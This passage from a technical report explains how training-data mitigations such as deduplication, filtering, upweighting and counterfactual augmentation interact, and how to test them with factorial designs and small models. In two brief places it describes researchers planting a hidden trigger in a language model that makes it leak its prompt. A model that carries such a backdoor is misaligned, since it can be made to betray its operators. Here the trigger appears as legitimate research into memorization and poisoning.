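| Car and background | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| Car only | 1.5 (right) | 1.5 (right) |

Before the correction, the matching object happened to cancel out the effect of the misleading background. Without the object's influence, the model starts to fail on images it used to get right. Alavi proved that in this simplified setting, removing another misleading feature never lowers accuracy on the worst-served group, although it can lower accuracy on others. This fits the UrbanCars results, where the accuracy drop when both features were mismatched shrank from 69.2 points to 62.4, even when the drop from mismatched backgrounds quadrupled.

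Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two misleading features, the background and a watermark. Removing the background's influence raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the watermark's influence too raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. A developer who reported only worst-group accuracy would have missed the drop in the other group.

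Partial fixes can do more damage when there are more misleading features. In a test with eight artificial misleading features, Alavi removed the influence of four, and accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

Correcting several patterns at once can avoid the problem if developers know which patterns to correct. Li and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, plus a component that estimates which layers to rely on for a new image. On UrbanCars, this method kept 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix of images and limited the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points.

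Such a list is much harder to write for large language models. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that removing known misleading features can push a model toward unknown ones. For example, a developer who swaps pronouns but not names might teach a model to rely on names instead. The survey adds that it is unclear how to prevent this when developers pretrain a model on general data and then fine-tune it. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, also does not settle how several misleading features affect one another.

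Automatic edits can also introduce errors, which do more harm when the correction is incomplete. In Alavi's bird experiment, some edits replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label. When the correct edits changed only the background, making 5% of all edits faulty in this way cut the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The model tolerated more faulty edits when the correct ones changed both the background and the watermark. Automatic gender swaps can also introduce errors, such as describing a man as pregnant, so developers should check a sample of the swapped texts before training on them.

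## How can a whole pipeline be tested?

Developers usually test a pipeline by changing one step and leaving the others alone. This shows how much the step matters in that pipeline, but not which other steps its effect depends on. To find that out, developers need to train models with several combinations of steps and measure every harm in each model. They can reduce the cost by training only some of the combinations, running several experiments in one model, or starting with small models.

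### What one-at-a-time tests miss

The tests of *CuraWeb*, a web dataset that the Chinese company Meituan released in July 2026, are typical. Its developers trained models with 3 billion parameters and replaced one component of the pipeline at a time. Scores fell when they used exact deduplication instead of deduplication by meaning, and when they sampled documents uniformly instead of favoring useful and varied ones. Filtering with rules alone left scores about the same but kept roughly half as much text.

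All ten benchmarks measured abilities such as mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. The sampling step draws high-value documents more often, so it could restore some of the exposure that deduplication removed. To find out, the developers would need to run a copying test on four models, one trained with both steps, one with neither, and one with each step alone.

Dropping one step at a time can make a useful step look worthless. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, removing either exact repeated passages or near-duplicates alone prevented most copying. If a pipeline did both, dropping either one would probably change little. A developer might conclude that neither was needed, drop both, and bring the copying back.

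Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, is more careful about what a pipeline's results can prove. Li trained a 135-million-parameter language model on a single graphics processor. For the second stage of training, the pipeline removed near-duplicates, repeated passages, low-quality text and benchmark questions, keeping 2.96 million of 9.65 million candidate records. Li reports how much several of the steps removed but doesn't credit any of them with a gain in performance, because Li didn't train a matching model without that step. Li trained each version only once, and so draws no conclusion from a difference of 0.0009 between two versions' average scores.

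### Which combinations to train

The table compares designs for a pipeline with k steps, each of which a developer can turn on or off.

| Design | Models needed | Models for six steps | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each step to raw data | k + 1 | 7 | Each step's effect by itself |
| Remove each step from the full pipeline | k + 1 | 7 | Each step's effect alongside all the others |
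| Do both | 2k + 2 | 14 | Whether a step's effect differs between raw data and the full pipeline |
| Train every combination | 2ᵏ | 64 | Every interaction |
| Train a chosen half of the combinations | 2ᵏ⁻¹ | 32 | Average effects and some interactions, if others are negligible |

Developers can screen a long pipeline with relatively little compute by measuring each step's effect twice, once on raw data and once in the full pipeline. If a step prevents 30 copies on raw data but only 5 in the full pipeline, its interactions with the other steps have reduced its effect by a total of 25 copies. A difference of zero doesn't rule out interactions, because a helpful one and a harmful one can cancel out.

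The next table shows an invented example in which a developer filters out harmful text, removes duplicates, and upweights the remaining counterexamples to a stereotype. The models without filtering have the same 40, 10, 70 and 35 copies as in the earlier example of deduplication and upweighting. The stereotype gap is the difference in a model's accuracy between texts that fit the stereotype and texts that contradict it.

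| Steps used | Copies per 10,000 prompts | Stereotype gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 |
| Filtering | 40 | 28 |
| Deduplication | 10 | 20 |
| Upweighting | 70 | 8 |
| Filtering and deduplication | 10 | 28 |
| Filtering and upweighting | 110 | 12 |
| Deduplication and upweighting | 35 | 8 |
| All three | 75 | 12 |

When the developer applies each step alone to the raw data, filtering has no effect on copying, deduplication prevents 30 copies and upweighting adds 30. If these effects added up, the full pipeline would produce 40 copies, the same as with raw data, but it produces 75.

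Removing filtering from the full pipeline cuts the count from 75 to 35, so filtering is part of the problem. Finding the step it conflicts with requires comparing the other models. Filtering makes no difference to copying on its own or with deduplication, but with upweighting it raises the count from 70 to 110. The interaction between filtering and upweighting is 110 − 40 − 70 + 40 = 40. A plausible cause is that the filter deletes many counterexamples, so the remaining ones need larger weights and the model memorizes more of them.

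The interaction between filtering and upweighting is also 40 when every model is trained on deduplicated data (75 − 10 − 35 + 10). Deduplication therefore doesn't change how the two affect each other, and there is no three-way interaction. With three steps, the two kinds of one-at-a-time test together cover all eight combinations, so the screening design can't be done with fewer models.

Before training any models, the developer has to decide what turning off a step means. Suppose the pipeline calculates loss weights from the filtered data. When training a model without filtering, the developer could keep those weights or recalculate them. Recalculating them tests the procedure the developer would actually use, while keeping them fixed helps explain why the steps conflict.

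When datasets differ in size, models trained on the same number of tokens make different numbers of passes over their data, and equalizing the passes makes them train for different lengths of time. The main comparison should follow the developer's actual training plan. An extra model trained on a random subset of the unfiltered data, matched in size to the filtered data, can show how much of a filter's effect comes from shrinking the dataset.

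None of these designs varies the order of the steps. A developer who is unsure whether to deduplicate before or after augmentation can treat the order as another factor with two settings, which doubles the number of combinations.

### Saving models with a half-fraction

Statisticians call a chosen subset of the combinations a fractional factorial design. For the three steps above, a developer could train four models, using each step alone and then all three together. To estimate the effect of deduplication, the developer compares the two models that have it with the two that don't:

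(10 + 75) / 2 − (40 + 70) / 2 = −12.5

Averaged over all eight models, deduplication prevents 32.5 copies. The estimate is wrong because, in the four models the developer trained, deduplication is on when filtering and upweighting are both on or both off, and off when only one of them is on. The estimate therefore includes half of the interaction between filtering and upweighting, or 20 copies, and no analysis of these four models can separate that interaction from the effect of deduplication.

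| Step | Average effect from eight models | Estimate from four models | Interaction that contributes half its size to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | +20 | +17.5 | Deduplication and upweighting (−5) |
| Deduplication | −32.5 | −12.5 | Filtering and upweighting (+40) |
| Upweighting | +47.5 | +47.5 | Filtering and deduplication (0) |

The other four models, the one with no steps and the three with two steps each, give an estimate of −52.5 for deduplication, which is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. Averaging −12.5 and −52.5 gives the correct figure, −32.5. A developer can therefore train half of the models first and train the rest if a result looks suspicious.

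Fractions work better for longer pipelines. With four steps and eight well-chosen models, only interactions among three steps distort the average effects, but the developer still can't distinguish interactions between pairs of steps from one another, such as filtering with deduplication from augmentation with upweighting. With five steps and 16 models, half as many as the full design needs, the developer can estimate each pair's interaction separately, as long as interactions among three or more steps are negligible.

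### Measuring every harm on every model

In the invented example, a developer might test deduplication for its effect on copying and upweighting for its effect on bias. Both would pass, because deduplication cuts the copying count from 40 to 10 and the full pipeline cuts the stereotype gap from 20 to 12 points. But the full pipeline's copying count is nearly twice that of a model trained on raw data, and the developer would discover this only by testing the full pipeline for copying.

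A filter for dangerous knowledge can leave the same gap if the developer tests only for that knowledge. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a new model's training data, and the model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of 90%. If the previous model scored 30%, the filter removed a sixth of the new model's gain. These scores measure only the ability that the filter targeted, so to find side effects, the developer would need to make the same comparison for bias, copying and later safety training. The developer could also usefully test whether the model became worse at recognizing attacks, since filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity.

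Developers should publish the result for every model, because the choice of scale can change which conflict looks most serious. In the invented example, deduplication and upweighting have an interaction of only −5 copies, compared with 40 for filtering and upweighting. But deduplication and upweighting have the larger interaction when measured as a ratio, where 1 means no interaction. Their ratio is 2, as before, compared with 110 × 40 / (40 × 70) = 1.6 for filtering and upweighting. Someone counting leaked texts would care more about the difference of 40, while someone checking whether deduplication still cuts copying by three quarters would care more about the ratio of 2.

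Overall results can hide serious harm to a small group. Forty extra copies in 10,000 prompts raise the overall copying rate by 0.4 percentage points. If all 40 came from 100 upweighted texts, the copying rate for those texts would have risen by 40 points. A random sample of prompts may include very few such texts, so developers should test them separately and in larger numbers.

Each combination also needs more than one training run. If the eight copying counts came from independent sets of prompts, the interaction of 40 would have a standard error of about 10. If retraining a model with a different random seed also typically changes its count by about 8, the standard error rises to 15. Three runs of each combination would lower it to about 9 but require training 24 models. The developer can train fewer models by first repeating only the raw-data model and the full pipeline to estimate how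 much results vary between runs, then repeating the combinations where a conflict seems likely.

### Running several experiments in one model

Some questions can be tested together in one model. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of them. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

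In one experiment, researchers inserted benchmark questions with their answers into a model's training data, repeating some more often than others. Four repetitions raised the model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. This let them measure the effect of several levels of repetition with one model. In other experiments, they taught the model invented facts, planted a hidden trigger that made it leak its prompt, and measured how quickly it forgot what it had learned.

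The method works only if the experiments don't affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk reproduced the findings of five earlier studies, which suggests the experiments didn't interfere much. The model's general ability also barely changed. It answered 55.15% of unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

They also tested for interference directly, using a method that developers can apply before a long training run. They took a saved checkpoint and trained it for another 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and once more with the data from all the experiments together. Each run used about 210 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in the main run.

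The test detected a known connection, in which training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. But the experiments had no significant effects on one another, and short runs with models of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters gave similar results. The test could have missed small effects, because scores on the mathematics task naturally varied by about one point.

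In a data pipeline, the short runs that each test one step would reveal side effects better than interactions between steps. If upweighting alone increased copying, its run would show that. But the filter in the invented example has no effect on copying until the developer adds upweighting, so the filter's own run would look harmless. The run with every step could reveal the problem but not which two steps caused it, so the developer would also need to test the steps in pairs.

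Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that change much of the training data or target similar behavior. Data mitigations often do both. The filters for Olmo 3, for instance, removed about 85% of its web documents.

The short runs are also unsuitable for steps that work by keeping text out of training. In one of the ten experiments, the model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although they had never appeared verbatim in its training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk couldn't include this experiment in the interference test because the saved checkpoint had already trained on the relevant text, and leaving it out for 100 more training steps would make no real difference. Filtering and deduplication have the same problem. The short runs are better suited to adding or upweighting text.

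A developer can reduce the number of full training runs by planting test texts. For example, to test whether filtering changes how much upweighting increases memorization, the developer could train one model on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and add the same invented biographies to both. Half of the biographies, chosen at random, would get a loss weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1. The two models would then provide all four results needed to measure the interaction. This wouldn't work for a stereotype score, because bias is a property of the whole model and can't be measured separately for each planted text.

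### Predicting conflicts without training

Researchers have also tried to predict conflicts from how each method works. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys how defenses against one risk affect other risks, mainly in classifiers. It proposes that overfitting and memorization cause most of these side effects, and lists factors that influence them, such as training set size. To predict a side effect, a developer finds the factors that a defense and a risk share. If the defense changes one of them in the direction that makes the risk worse, the developer predicts that the risk will rise.

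The factors can have opposite effects. Fairness training moves some records closer to the boundary between a model's classes, which makes membership inference easier, but it can also make the model rely on more stable features, which makes inference harder. The developer then has to judge which factor matters more. The survey treats distance to the boundary as one of the dominant factors, so it predicts a higher risk.

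That prediction fits the results of Chang and Shokri, whose fairness constraint exposed small subgroups, but not plain reweighting, which slightly reduced the risk in many of the tests by Suleymanov and colleagues. A single prediction for all fairness methods therefore can't replace testing the particular method.

The survey reports that the guideline agreed with earlier research in most cases, but gives no percentage, and the guideline was itself based on much of that research. The survey also made two new predictions, and both held in small networks trained on census data. Fairness training made it harder to reconstruct people's records when the data had 10 attributes, but not when it had 20 or 30. Publishing explanations of a model's decisions helped an attacker work out what share of the training records were women's. Two correct predictions are encouraging but weak evidence, since two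 random guesses about whether a risk would rise or fall would both be right a quarter of the time.

Def\Con, a later checklist by Duddu and colleagues, correctly classified seven of eight combinations from earlier research and 27 of 30 new ones. Eight of the new combinations conflicted in the experiments, and the checklist identified five of them. It raised no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy was 81%. The researchers then adjusted the defenses' settings, which resolved one of the missed conflicts and raised balanced accuracy to 86%. The simpler rule based on stages of training identified none of the eight conflicts.

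These tests used small classifiers for pictures of clothes and faces. The researchers left out the methods most like data mitigations. They excluded methods that remove suspicious training examples because earlier work had found them unreliable, and a method that makes training data fairer because it didn't work on their images.

The checklist could also miss an important conflict between data steps. When two defenses act at the same stage, it predicts a conflict only if the later one changes the whole model or every record. Deduplication deletes particular records, so the checklist would probably predict no conflict if deduplication ran after counterfactual augmentation, even though deduplication could delete most of the swapped copies. For longer sequences, the checklist covers only pairs of defenses, so it can't predict a conflict that appears only when three are present.

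Developers can still use such predictions to decide which combinations to test first, since checking a pair takes minutes. They shouldn't skip the test just because they predict that a combination is compatible.

### Do small models predict what large ones will do?

Small models make thorough testing practical. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to a model's parameters times its training tokens. Training eight models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each would take less than one five-thousandth of the computing power used for the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The savings are only useful if the results also hold for larger models.

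Research on this question has mostly been about choosing data that makes models more capable. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 datasets with different sources, filtering and deduplication. It ranked them using GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters, then using Pythia models with 1 billion parameters, adjusting the larger models' training settings for each dataset. The two rankings differed considerably when the small models were trained with a common learning rate.

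The researchers trained small models on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original version gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate. A developer who tried only one of these rates could have drawn the wrong conclusion about deduplication.

To explain such reversals, Wang and colleagues approximate how a single training step changes the loss on held-out text:

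change in loss ≈ −ηa + (η² / 2)c

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training data's gradient matches the gradient for the held-out text, and c measures the curvature of the loss in the direction of the step. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 20, while dataset B has a = 0.9 and c = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0090 and B by 0.0085, so A looks better. At 0.03, A lowers it by 0.0210 and B by 0.0225, so B looks better.

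The curvature term shrinks faster than the other term as the learning rate falls. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a very low rate. When they cut the rate to a thirtieth of its usual value, the correlation between the small and large models' rankings rose above 0.95, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

This remedy may not suit tests of memorization. A model trained at a very low learning rate might barely fit any individual text, so it could appear safe whatever the data contained. It is probably better to test for copying with the same kind of learning rate schedule as the planned model, and to repeat the test at a few different rates.

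The reliability of small models also depends on what developers measure. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and checked how well the small models predicted the best data for the largest. Predicting results on MMLU and ARC took much less compute than predicting results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Results on SocialIQA, a test about social situations, were hard to predict at every size.

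*Signal and Noise* (2025) gives one reason that small experiments can fail. On some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until they have had a lot of training. On such a benchmark, a filter for dangerous knowledge would seem to have no effect in a small model, which couldn't answer the questions even without the filter.

The effect of model size varied among the models that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained. The attack that made a model leak its prompt worked even at 179 million parameters, but only models with at least 546 million parameters could solve the mathematical problems. The effect of repeating benchmark answers grew with model size. In general, changes to the data had larger effects on larger models, so testing on a small model can reveal a problem but may underestimate it.

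Predicting interactions is likely to be harder than ranking datasets. An interaction combines four results, each with its own error, and the underlying effects may grow at different rates as models get larger. So developers should measure an important interaction in models of at least two or three sizes. If it keeps growing, they have reason to expect it in the full model, but if it shrinks or changes direction, they need a test closer to the final size.

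### A practical test sequence

Developers could combine these methods as follows:

1. **List the steps in order.** For each one, write down the harm it targets, the test for that harm, and what it deletes, adds or repeats. Look for later steps that could delete what an earlier one added, need what an earlier one deleted, or repeat what an earlier one deduplicated. Decide now which increases in harm would be unacceptable.

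2. **Measure the data after every step.** Count the tokens, groups, counterexamples and near-duplicates that remain, and calculate the highest exposure of any text. This requires no training. The developers of *CuraWeb* measured the variety of topics after each stage and found that most of the loss came from the last two, when they selected and sampled documents for their value. Such measures need careful reading. The share of distinct word sequences in CuraWeb also fell in those two stages, but the developers attribute this to longer documents, and the number of distinct sequences rose.

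3. **Plant test texts.** Insert invented biographies or passages with different numbers of copies and different loss weights, choosing at random which text gets which treatment. Keep a similar set out of training for comparison. Plant some near-copies as well, and run all of the texts through the pipeline so that the steps can act on them.

4. **Screen the steps with small models.** Train one on raw data, one on the full pipeline, one with each step alone and one with each step missing. Test every model for every harm, with separate results for small groups and for upweighted texts. Repeat the raw-data and full-pipeline models with several seeds.

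5. **Test the suspicious pairs.** If a step's effect differs between raw data and the full pipeline, train the four combinations of that step and its most likely partner, with several seeds for each. Keep the other steps as they will be in the final pipeline. If there are many possible partners, use a fractional design.

6. **Increase the size.** Repeat the most important comparisons with larger models, and vary the learning rate. Check that each test can detect a difference at the size in question. A copying test is uninformative if the model can't reproduce even the planted texts with the most copies.

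7. **Test the final model before and after post-training.** Data that makes a base model look safer can make later corrections less effective, as happened when researchers left 4chan posts out of training. If a harm is higher than the smaller models predicted, return to the combinations and find out which steps are responsible before adding another mitigation.
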